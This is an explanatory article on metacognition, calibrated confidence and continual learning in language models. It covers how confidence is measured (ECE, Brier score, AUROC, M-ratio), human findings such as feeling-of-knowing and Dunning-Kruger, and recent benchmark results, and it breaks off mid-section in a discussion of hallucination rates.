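# Metacognition, Calibrated Self-Knowledge and Continual Learning in Language Models

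## What is said to be missing, and how does a deployed language model work?

Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. Continual learning is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills from a stream of experience without losing earlier ones. Psychologists have long studied metacognition in people, and computer scientists have worked on continual learning in neural networks since at least the 1980s. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often state wrong answers with confidence, and they learn nothing lasting from ordinary use. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note that researchers frequently count metacognition among the things current AI lacks. The keynote abstract *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025)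 makes the same remark about continual learning.

### A mistake that comes back

In the blog post *Why Your AI Agent Keeps Making the Same Mistakes* (2026), a user describes an AI agent (a language model set up to carry out tasks with software tools) that prepared briefs for meetings. The agent guessed a full name from an email handle and put the wrong person in the brief. It did the same with another handle in the same session. The agent fixed the brief after the user corrected it, but guessed again in the next session.

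The brief presented a guess exactly as it would have presented a fact. Either the system had no usable signal that the name was doubtful, or it had one that the brief did not express. Judging how one is doing is called monitoring. A careful assistant with any doubt would also have acted on it, for example by looking up the handle in the company directory. Acting on one's own judgment is called control. The system also lacked retention, because the correction worked for the rest of the conversation but had no effect afterwards.

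An agent can have some of these capacities without the others. With perfect retention but no monitoring, it would never again guess a name from a handle after being corrected, but it would keep guessing at everything else until someone corrected it there too (the agent in the story also got days of the week wrong). An agent with good monitoring and control but no retention would look up the same handle every morning, and its user might never notice that it had forgotten.

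To remedy this, the user wrote a rule that the agent's software loads at the start of each session. It tells the agent never to guess names, but to check a list of stakeholders, then the directory, and to show the raw handle if neither has the name. The rule provides retention because it is stored outside the model and reloaded each time. It also provides some control, since it requires the lookup however sure the model is, but it does not change the model's monitoring.

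One user's story is weak evidence, but larger tests found similar results. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) criticised commercial assistants for harmful replies. The assistants acknowledged the criticism within the session, but 96–100% of the same prompts drew harmful replies again in fresh sessions. Written lessons help, though less than the blog post might suggest. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) followed 185 earlier mistakes by agents and counted a mistake as avoided only if the agent succeeded at the task in all three later encounters. Agents avoided 9.7% of the mistakes without stored lessons and 18.9% with them.

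### Monitoring and control

The vocabulary comes from research on human memory and learning. In 1979 the psychologist John Flavell wrote of metacognitive knowledge, meaning roughly what people know about their own thinking and about which strategies suit which tasks. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split cognition into an object-level, which carries out tasks such as storing or recalling a word, and a meta-level, which has a model of the object-level. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops an action. They compare this to a telephone handset, with one end for listening and the other for speaking.

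Nelson and Narens give the example of a student preparing for an exam. She decides how well she needs to know each item, studies one, and judges how well she now knows it. If the judgment falls short of her target, she keeps studying, perhaps with a different strategy, and if it reaches the target, she stops. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes such arrangements as feedback loops. A learner can follow this process and still stop too early. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, people were told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall, and they then recalled 49% of the items.

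Control alone provides no information about the system being controlled, so a system that regulates itself also needs monitoring. Monitoring, however, can exist without control. Nelson and Narens allow for a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. Similarly, a language model might carry a usable signal that an answer is doubtful and still give the answer without qualification. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems keep a stable identity over time, describes a familiar symptom in which a model admits it is unsure about something and then, shortly afterwards in the same conversation, states it as fact. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the model stopped monitoring its uncertainty or monitored it without using the result to control its answer.

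Nelson and Narens also treated people's reports about their own minds as behaviour to compare with performance rather than as accounts to trust, much as a student of optics examines a telescope to find out where it distorts. A model's stated confidence should be treated the same way, usually by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes knowledge, monitoring and control in a single definition of metacognition. The framework covers what a system can do and leaves open how it does it, so researchers can test a neural network without first settling whether it contains anything like a meta-level.

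Much of the AI literature uses "metacognition" more loosely. Liu and colleagues find that the term has no agreed definition and that papers often apply it to any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. One group they cite uses it to mean the evaluation of competence from internal representations. Another uses "metacognitive confidence" for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A third writer asks for observable changes of strategy when the demands of a task change. The definition matters when interpreting results, because revising answers on request shows monitoring only if the model mainly revises the ones that were wrong, rather than rewriting good and bad answers alike.

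### Continual learning

Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, define continual learning as the ability to "acquire, retain, and refine knowledge over time". Researchers who build these systems usually add two conditions, which *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* states explicitly: the data change over time, and the learner cannot freely revisit old data. These conditions distinguish continual learning from some related problems. In transfer learning, a model reuses what it learned on one task for another, and it is acceptable for it to get worse at the original task. In multi-task learning, the model gets all the tasks at once. In online learning, it gets a stream of examples, but typically for a single task that stays the same. Continual learning requires the model to learn from changing data while keeping its older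 abilities. Ordinary training tends to destroy those abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

Burnell and colleagues distinguish learning, the acquisition of knowledge, from memory, its maintenance over time. By these definitions, the agent with the email handles learned, because it took in the correction and applied it for the rest of the conversation. It did not retain the correction after that because of how a deployed model works.

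### From training to an answer

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the whole process in equations. It begins with pretraining. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words, drawn from a vocabulary of some 50,000 to 100,000. The training text runs to between 1 and 20 trillion of them. For each position in the text the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights, the network's numerical parameters, to reduce the loss

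L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(next token | tokens before it),

where θ stands for all the weights together. The loss is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Facts about the world get into the weights because they help with this prediction.

The developer then trains the same network further, in a stage called post-training, so that it follows instructions and behaves as an assistant should. This stage uses people's preferences between answers, or automatic checks on problems with verifiable solutions. Afterwards, the developer freezes the weights and deploys the model.

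A user's request then goes into the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Krishnamurthy puts its typical length at around 100,000 tokens. It holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any files or search results that the surrounding software has added. From this text and the fixed weights the network computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

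p(token i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ).

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how much probability goes to less likely tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. A 300-token answer takes 300 such steps.

This procedure produced the wrong name in the meeting brief. After a handle and a space for a name, the model gives some plausible name a high probability, and the software samples it. The agent consults the directory only if the tokens that request a lookup are probable at that point, and either training or an instruction in the context can make them probable. No separate component checks whether the model knows the answer before it starts writing, though the network's internal computations may contain some information about whether it does.

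Answering a request does not change a model's weights. A correction in the conversation affects later answers because it is part of the text from which the network computes its scores. This adaptation without any change to the weights is called in-context learning. It can be quick and effective, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the context window. *The Narrative Continuity Test* describes a model in use as a fixed function from context to next-token probabilities. Given a new context, such a function retains nothing from the old one. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes that models have a vast store of knowledge in their weights and a large working space in their context, but no way to move information from the context into the weights. It compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

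### What survives from call to call

Even within one conversation, the model itself keeps nothing. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, documents its main programming interface as stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation history with every request. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the model's training data. Understanding Data, an online glossary, defines a session as one continuous conversation that accumulates history in that window. The harness keeps this history. It is the software around the model that manages its context, tools, memory and repeated calls.

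A single call to a language model is still turn-based, meaning that the model answers a message and then waits. But users now see agents that run for hours or days, because a harness calls the model repeatedly. For example, the model might output a request to search a directory. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle continues until the task is done or something stops it.

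A long run produces more text than the context window can hold. For this case, Anthropic mainly recommends compaction, which replaces the accumulated history with a shorter version. The next call does not receive anything the shorter version omits. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes the podcaster's complaint that Anthropic's coding agent often undoes an optimization he and the agent had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. An agent can therefore lose a lesson within a single session, so it is useful to ask what state survives each boundary in any such system.

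| Where the information sits | What changes it | At the next call | In a new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Same as before | Same, unless the provider has changed the model |
| Context window | Messages, files and tool results | The harness sends it again, in full or shortened | Starts afresh |
| External memory (notes, files, databases) | Software, a user or the agent itself | Counts if the harness loads it | Counts if the harness loads it |

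An assistant that greets a returning user by name relies on what the bottom row of the table describes. The University of Sydney (2025) explains that the application stores information about the user, while the model stays unchanged until someone retrains it. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by using a calculator.

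### How the weights do change

Providers update weights centrally and release the result as a new model, sometimes in quick succession. The newsletter Last Week in AI (2026) reported in late September that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna and, a week later, GPT-6.1 Sol, while Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A user's correction can reach the weights this way only if the provider collects it and trains on it, and it then affects every user of the new model. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* says that no company yet updates weights continuously from user data at scale, and it does not count frequent releases as continual learning.

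People disagree about whether this arrangement leaves out something essential. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. Patel's best argument is an analogy in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. A student who has never played the saxophone tries it once, writes notes and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes, tries, adds to them and leaves. Patel argues that no amount of notes will let the last student play well on a first attempt. Others, including the researcher Nathan Lambert, think better handling of context, richer memory and more frequent updates will amount to much the same thing as continual learning.

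The saxophone is a good example for Patel's side because nobody can put the skill of playing it fully into words, whereas the rule about email handles fits in a sentence. The more the work people want from a deployed model resembles following that rule rather than playing the saxophone, the more notes can help. Patel's example of a writing style falls somewhere in between. He says that a model picks up a feel for the style during a session and loses it at the end. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* replies that loading a file of well-chosen samples at the start of a session might bring most of it back.

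## How is self-knowledge measured, and how good are people at it?

Suppose the agent that guessed a name from an email handle had also reported 80% confidence in its guess. We would need many guesses to judge whether that confidence was sensible, because a single guess is either right or wrong. Calibration is good if names given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Metacognitive sensitivity is good if the agent reports higher confidence for the names it gets right than for those it gets wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often conflate the two, although a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

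### Calibration and sensitivity

Computer scientists usually summarise calibration as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the total. Perfect calibration gives 0.

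The Brier score, which began as a way of grading weather forecasts, needs no bins. Let f be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let c be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier = (1/N) Σ (f − c)².

Lower is better, and anyone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Fleming and Lau split the score into three parts:

Brier = c̄(1 − c̄) + C − R.

Here c̄ is overall accuracy, so the first part depends only on how often the answers are right. C is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. R, called resolution, is the average squared gap between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy. R is large when high-confidence answers are right much more often than low-confidence ones.

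The usual measure of sensitivity is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For confidence it has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = P(the right answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(the two are tied).

An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Only the order of the ratings matters, so subtracting 20 points from every rating does not change the AUROC. Psychologists call this measure the "type 2" AUROC because the task is to judge one's own answers rather than the outside world.

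### Two systems compared

System A reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right. System B gets half of its answers right, and reports 99% confidence in the right ones and 95% in the wrong ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.48 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

If each stated confidence level has its own bin, B's calibration error is ½ × |1 − 0.99| + ½ × |0 − 0.95| = 0.48. With ten bins of equal width, 95% and 99% would fall into the same bin, and the error would be |0.50 − 0.97| = 0.47. The difference is small here, but when a bin mixes overconfident and underconfident answers, their errors can cancel out.

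Someone with 100 answers from A can expect about 30 errors and decide whether that is good enough. But they can't use A's numbers to find the errors. Checking 30 answers at random would catch about nine errors.

A user who took B's numbers literally would accept all 100 answers and get 50 wrong. But a user who had first marked a batch of B's earlier answers would have seen that every answer at 95% was wrong, and could reject the 95% answers among the 100 and keep the rest. Replacing 95% with 0% and 99% with 100% would make B perfectly calibrated without changing B itself. No such replacement can help with A, because A gives every answer the same number.

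This is a reason to care more about sensitivity than calibration when both are poor, since calibration is often easier to repair from outside. The repair needs marked answers, and it lasts only as long as new questions resemble the old ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) calls a confidence score with no sensitivity "entirely uninformative". That is true of individual answers, but the user can still learn from A's 70% how often to expect an error.

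### Allowing for difficulty

AUROC is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge because it also depends on how hard the test is. On a harder test, more of a student's answers are guesses, and even a student with perfect insight cannot know which guesses will turn out right. Her AUROC therefore falls even though her insight hasn't changed. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found this effect in three human datasets. On average, AUROC was about 2.3 standard deviations higher in the easiest conditions than in the hardest.

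Psychologists correct for difficulty with signal detection theory. Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces an internal signal somewhere on a single scale. Signals from positive and negative sentences form two bell curves of equal width, and the person answers "positive" whenever the signal passes some cut-off. The distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

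d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the person calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences they call positive. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A person who tends to say "positive" will have more hits and more false alarms, which in theory leaves d′ unchanged.

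Once d′ and the cut-off are known, the theory predicts how well an ideal observer's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones. Maniscalco and Lau ran this reasoning backwards. Their measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the person actually gave. Software typically estimates it by searching for the value that makes those ratings most probable. The M-ratio then compares the two:

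M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′.

Suppose the person with a d′ of 2, who is right 84% of the time, has a meta-d′ of 1.2. This person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as that of an ideal observer who is right 73% of the time. The M-ratio is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. On Fleming and Lau's interpretation, 40% of the evidence available for the decision was lost when the person judged their confidence.

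An M-ratio of 1 means confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answer. Lower values mean some of that evidence is lost, and at 0 the ratings are no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues explain that values above 1 are possible because confidence can also reflect information that did not drive the answer. For example, someone who presses the wrong key and notices at once will give that answer a very low rating.

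The correction is good but imperfect. In Rahnev's data, the M-ratio fell slightly as tasks got easier, by about 0.2 standard deviations. It also varied considerably from day to day. When 70 people took the same kind of test on six days, the M-ratio's test-retest reliability was only 0.42 (1 would be perfect agreement), even with 400 trials per estimate. One person's M-ratio from a short test is therefore weak evidence about that person, though averages over many people are more stable.

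### How well people do

The modern study of these judgments began with the familiar experience of being unable to recall a name while feeling sure of knowing it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether this feeling is accurate. People tried to recall answers, judged whether they would recognise the ones they had missed, and then took a recognition test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the feeling was a relatively accurate guide to what was still in memory. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, also tested how well the feeling predicts relearning an answer and identifying it by sight.

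To make a judgment of learning, a person studies a word pair and then estimates the chance of recalling the second word later when shown the first. Nelson and Dunlosky (1991) compared judgments made immediately after study with judgments made after a delay. The rank correlation between judgment and later recall, which can range from −1 to 1, was about 0.4 for immediate judgments and 0.9 for delayed ones. This is probably because a person who judges immediately still has the pair in mind, while a person who judges later has to try to retrieve it from long-term memory. Fleming and Lau caution that this kind of correlation also shifts with task performance and with a general habit of giving high or low ratings, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact values.

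People do less well on calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) showed people children's drawings and asked whether each came from Europe or Asia. Their answers were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions like these and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

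Part of the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones may come from the rating scale. In a task with two choices, the scale usually runs from 50% to 100%. Random variation in the ratings can therefore only make someone who is guessing look overconfident and someone who is always right look underconfident. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argued that such effects explain much of the pattern. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) points out that apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy for someone who faces unequal rewards and penalties.

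*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) analysed M-ratios in the Confidence Database, a large shared collection of experiments in which people rated their confidence. Among people who had done at least 400 trials and performed clearly above chance, the typical M-ratio was close to 0.8, which means that people lose some information when they judge their own answers but keep most of it. About 2% of these people had negative ratios and 4% had ratios above 1.5, which Guggenmos regards as unrealistic, so individual values again need careful interpretation.

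An average also hides differences between tasks. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues, 2020) tested 181 students on four two-choice tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general-knowledge questions, solving a working-memory puzzle, and judging which of two circles held more dots. M-ratios were highest for the two memory tasks and lowest for the dots. People with a high ratio on one task tended to have a high ratio on the others, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.69, although the lowest could have been due to chance. Human self-knowledge thus seems to be partly one general skill and partly several separate ones, so a comparison between people and models on one task may not hold on another.

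### Where the feeling of confidence comes from

Hart thought memory had a monitor that could check whether an item was in storage. The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed instead that people infer that they know something from cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind or how many fragments of it they can retrieve, rather than by checking memory directly. These cues usually accompany real knowledge, so confidence is usually informative. When a cue is misleading, confidence should be wrong in a predictable direction, which experimenters can test.

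Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) tested how ease of retrieval affects people's predictions about their own memory. People answered easy general-knowledge questions and predicted whether they would later recall giving each answer. They expected to remember the answers that had come quickly, but they remembered more of those that had come slowly, probably because the effort of finding them left a stronger memory.

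Rhodes and Castel (2008) showed people words in either 18-point or 48-point type and asked them to estimate their chance of recalling each one. People gave higher estimates for the large words, but recalled large and small words about equally well. One explanation is that large words are easier to read and people mistake easy reading for good learning. Mueller and colleagues (2014) found no sign that people processed the large words more easily, and concluded that people believe large print is more memorable. On either explanation, people based their estimates on something other than the state of their memory.

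The feeling of knowing also appears to depend on cues. Schacter and Worling (1985), in *Attribute Information and the Feeling-of-Knowing*, found that people who could not recall an item identified its attributes more accurately when they felt they knew it. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, asked 26 people about fragments of answers they could not recall. The feeling of knowing predicted later recognition only when people had some correct partial knowledge. This fits Koriat's account, but it also makes the two views less distinct, because a correct fragment of an answer is both a cue and part of the memory itself.

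Koriat later proposed that confidence reflects self-consistency. On this view, a person considers a question by drawing several candidate answers or arguments from memory, and feels sure if most of them agree. This implies that people should feel confident in popular answers, even wrong ones, and Koriat found that they do. On questions that most people get wrong, those who give the wrong answer are more confident than those who give the right one. Steyvers and Peters note that computer scientists independently developed a similar method for language models, in which they ask a model the same question many times and treat agreement among its answers as confidence. If Koriat is right, this method should have the same weakness, since it would assign high confidence to a widely repeated mistake.

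Predicting one's own memory performance accurately is not enough to show special access to one's memory, because some questions are hard for nearly everyone, and a person can guess without introspection that they will fail them. *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) therefore compares a person's own feeling of knowing with two other predictors, other people's average feeling of knowing and the difficulty of the item. A person's feeling of knowing may still be useful if it predicts no better than these, but it is then poor evidence that they have access to private information about their memory.

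### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about human self-knowledge is that the least skilled people are the least aware of their lack of skill. Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave people tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them to estimate their rank. On average, the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at about the 62nd. The best performers underestimated their rank. Kruger and Dunning concluded that incompetence prevents people from noticing it.

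But the same pattern can appear when everyone has equal insight into their own ability. If everyone guessed that they were at the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, would overestimate by about 50 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is about the 88th, would underestimate by about 26. The pattern requires only that most people think they are a little above average and that their guesses are loosely related to their real scores. Krueger and Mueller made this argument in 2002, and Kruger and Dunning replied that the effect survived a correction for unreliable tests. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) compared the measured and self-estimated intelligence of 929 people using methods that avoid this problem, and found little evidence that less able people judged themselves less accurately.

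Fleming and Lau object that a single rating of one's overall performance cannot show whether a person tends to give high ratings or is unable to tell good answers from bad ones. People who do badly on a task should have lower sensitivity on it anyway, for the same reason that AUROC falls on hard tests. The interesting claim is that they also have a lower M-ratio, and testing it requires confidence ratings on many separate questions. The original result shows that many poor performers overrate themselves, but it does not establish that lack of skill causes a lack of insight.

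### Animals that can decline a test

Animals cannot state their confidence as a percentage, so researchers give them a way to act on doubt. Smith and colleagues (1995) trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a high tone and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial and move on to an easy one. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones close to the boundary, where it made the most mistakes. People given a similar task did much the same.

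Sceptics replied that the dolphin could have learned to use the third paddle without monitoring anything. Tones just below the boundary often went unrewarded, so it could have learned that the third paddle was the best response to them, much as it had learned how to respond to the other tones.

Hampton (2001) designed an experiment with rhesus monkeys to meet this objection. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test or decline it. A right answer earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing, while declining earned a less attractive but certain reward. Because the monkey chose before it saw the test, it could not base its choice on how hard the test looked. On some trials it had to take the test, and the two monkeys did worse on these than on tests they had chosen, so they had evidently declined when their memory was weak. They also declined more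 often when Hampton had shown them no picture.

The difference in accuracy between chosen and forced tests serves the same purpose as AUROC does for people who give ratings. Other experiments use waiting time. Steyvers and Peters report that rats wait longer for a food reward after decisions they are more confident in, a pattern that matches the explicit ratings of people and monkeys. Fleming and Lau accept that some animals have metacognitive sensitivity, but in 2014 nobody knew whether macaques had M-ratios like those of humans. Researchers have since adapted opt-out games for language models, because a choice with consequences does not depend on the model's reports about itself.

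### Applying the measures to language models

Researchers can ask a language model to rate its confidence on thousands of questions. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 to 20,000 trials for each estimate, far more than is feasible in most human experiments. With samples this large, random error is a minor problem, but there are larger problems that more data cannot remove.

A researcher can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a number, by computing one from the probabilities it gives to possible answers, or by showing it its own answer and measuring how much probability it puts on "true" rather than "false". Steyvers and Peters report that confidence taken from token probabilities tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated in words. A model that scores poorly on stated confidence may therefore contain a better signal than it expresses. The order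 of the questions matters too, because a model that answers first can simply stand by what it wrote when asked whether it knows the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by asking the two questions in separate conversations.

The rating scale can also affect the results. Servajean and Servajean cite evidence that changing the scale from 0–10 to 0–20 changes a model's measured metacognitive efficiency, and in one of their own tasks a model used essentially two of the five available points. The wording of a scale can also be ambiguous for people. Mazancieux and colleagues told participants that 0% confidence meant a guess, although a guess between two answers is right half the time. They decided not to subtract accuracy from confidence because the result would have depended on how each person understood 0%.

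Question difficulty causes the most misleading comparisons, because a strong model finds most questions easy. Park and colleagues note that a model that gets 90% of questions right can claim to know every answer and be correct about itself 90% of the time, with no idea which answers are wrong. They prefer a type 2 d′, which compares how often the model claims knowledge when it is right and when it is wrong. Fleming and Lau advise against that measure because it assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, which signal detection theory itself implies is false. AUROC avoids that assumption but still rises with accuracy. In one comparison of two models on two different tasks, Servajean and Servajean found that one model scored higher on AUROC and the other on the M-ratio.

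The M-ratio would be the natural choice for such comparisons, but it needs a task with two possible answers. People mostly ask models open questions, and a reply may contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong. Researchers can still mark each reply as correct or incorrect and compute meta-d′, but the two bell curves behind the formula then no longer correspond to anything in the task, and some prefer not to use it there. Others turn open questions into a choice between two answers. The formula then applies, but the model has been told that one of the answers is right, information that the agent with the email handle did not have.

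## Do language models know when their answers are likely to be right?

Early research suggested that large models often know when their answers are likely to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that the probabilities large models gave to multiple-choice options matched their accuracy fairly well. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that the model was well calibrated after pretraining, but that post-training made its calibration worse. Both results came from probabilities inside the network, which most users never see. Later researchers also asked models to state their confidence or act on it, covered more subjects, and measured sensitivity as well as calibration. Liu and colleagues describe the sensitivity found so far as generally weak to moderate, but it varies widely between models.

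### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions in six tasks. In five of the tasks, a model chose between given answers and then had to say whether it wanted to keep or withdraw its choice. The main measure is

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

A model scores 0 if it withdraws right and wrong answers equally often, and 100 if it withdraws all its wrong answers and no right ones.

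Eight models averaged at least 15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 39, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 32. GPT-5.4 averaged 28. Five other models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers, although all of them were right on four of the five tasks.

Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and withdraw delta, so the two measures look unrelated, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will withdraw its right answers or its wrong ones. Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted, which fits some models but not the overall correlation. GLM-5, for example, came first for accuracy and ninth for withdraw delta, while Haiku came thirteenth and second.

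Scores on individual tasks are fragile because accurate models make few mistakes. Sonnet scored 93 points on a task about comparing quantities and only 8 on a task about learning made-up words. It got 97.7% of the 88 quantity questions right, so it made only two mistakes. Withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones would give 93 points. Without the quantity task, Sonnet's average would fall from 39 to about 26.

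Another problem is that a model may choose "keep" every time even if it knows which answers are less likely to be right. Suppose it is 95% sure of most answers and 70% sure of the rest. It may sensibly keep them all, since even the doubtful ones are probably right. The withdraw delta would then be 0, but the AUROC, which uses the order of the confidence levels, could be well above 0.5. Cacioli accepts that the question may measure a model's style of response as much as its monitoring.

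The same difficulty affects the sixth task, in which a model decides before answering whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for at most half credit or decline for a quarter. Under these rules, a model should answer directly whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6% of the questions directly. Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers but don't use the result to regulate what they do. However, Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so most of its choices were good.

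The battery's most worrying result comes from six questions that Cacioli designed to mislead. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and chose to bet on every one. This resembles Koriat's finding that people are confident in popular wrong answers. A model that does well on ordinary questions may show no useful doubt about misleading ones.

### Confidence in a diagnosis

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested one difficult medical judgment, whether a patient's cognitive problems come from an Alzheimer-type disorder or from depression. Nazzal wrote 45 artificial cases that varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Each case appeared with three prompt wordings, for a total of 135 trials. The evidence favoured neither diagnosis in 27 trials,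 so only the other 108 had a right answer.

The main model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano, was right 93.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 78% and an AUROC of 0.88. Its confidence fell by about 5 points when information was missing, as it should, but barely changed when evidence conflicted. This mattered most in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's and some signs of depression, where the model was right 44% of the time but its average confidence was 73%.

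Nazzal presents the results as evidence against the view that medical confidence scores from language models are useless. The scores do show some sensitivity to whether an answer is right, as measured by AUROC, but the M-ratio was about 0.31, far below the typical human value of 0.8. The two figures are compatible because the M-ratio allows for how easy the model found the cases. Neither can be estimated very precisely, because the model gave only seven wrong answers, and five of those came from the same three cases in different wordings.

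Nazzal also measured AUROCs of 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.79 for gpt-4.1-mini and 0.64 for gpt-5-nano. GPT-5 made only six mistakes and gpt-4.1-mini four, so the difference between their AUROCs could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 made none, so its AUROC was undefined, but its average confidence was only 79%. Researchers need harder questions to test whether the best models recognise their mistakes.

### What a "hallucination rate" counts

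*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Even the most accurate model misses about a third of the questions. A model can also decline to answer. This amounts to a confidence rating with only two levels, but users see it.

The firm defines its hallucination rate as

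hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gives no partly right answers, and has a hallucination rate of 59%. It gets about 24 of the other 40 questions wrong and declines about 16. Of the 84 answers it gives, about 24, or 29%, are wrong.

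Artificial Analysis's November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, at maximum effort. Its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the firm's leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest of all, 4%.

The leaderboard also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From the net score N and the hallucination rate h, we can work out how many answers were right:

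right = (N + 100h) / (1 + h).

For Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, this gives (48 + 50) / 1.5, or about 65. The table shows the results for three models. The firm published the accuracy and net score for Claude Fable 5.1, and the hallucination rate can be calculated from them.

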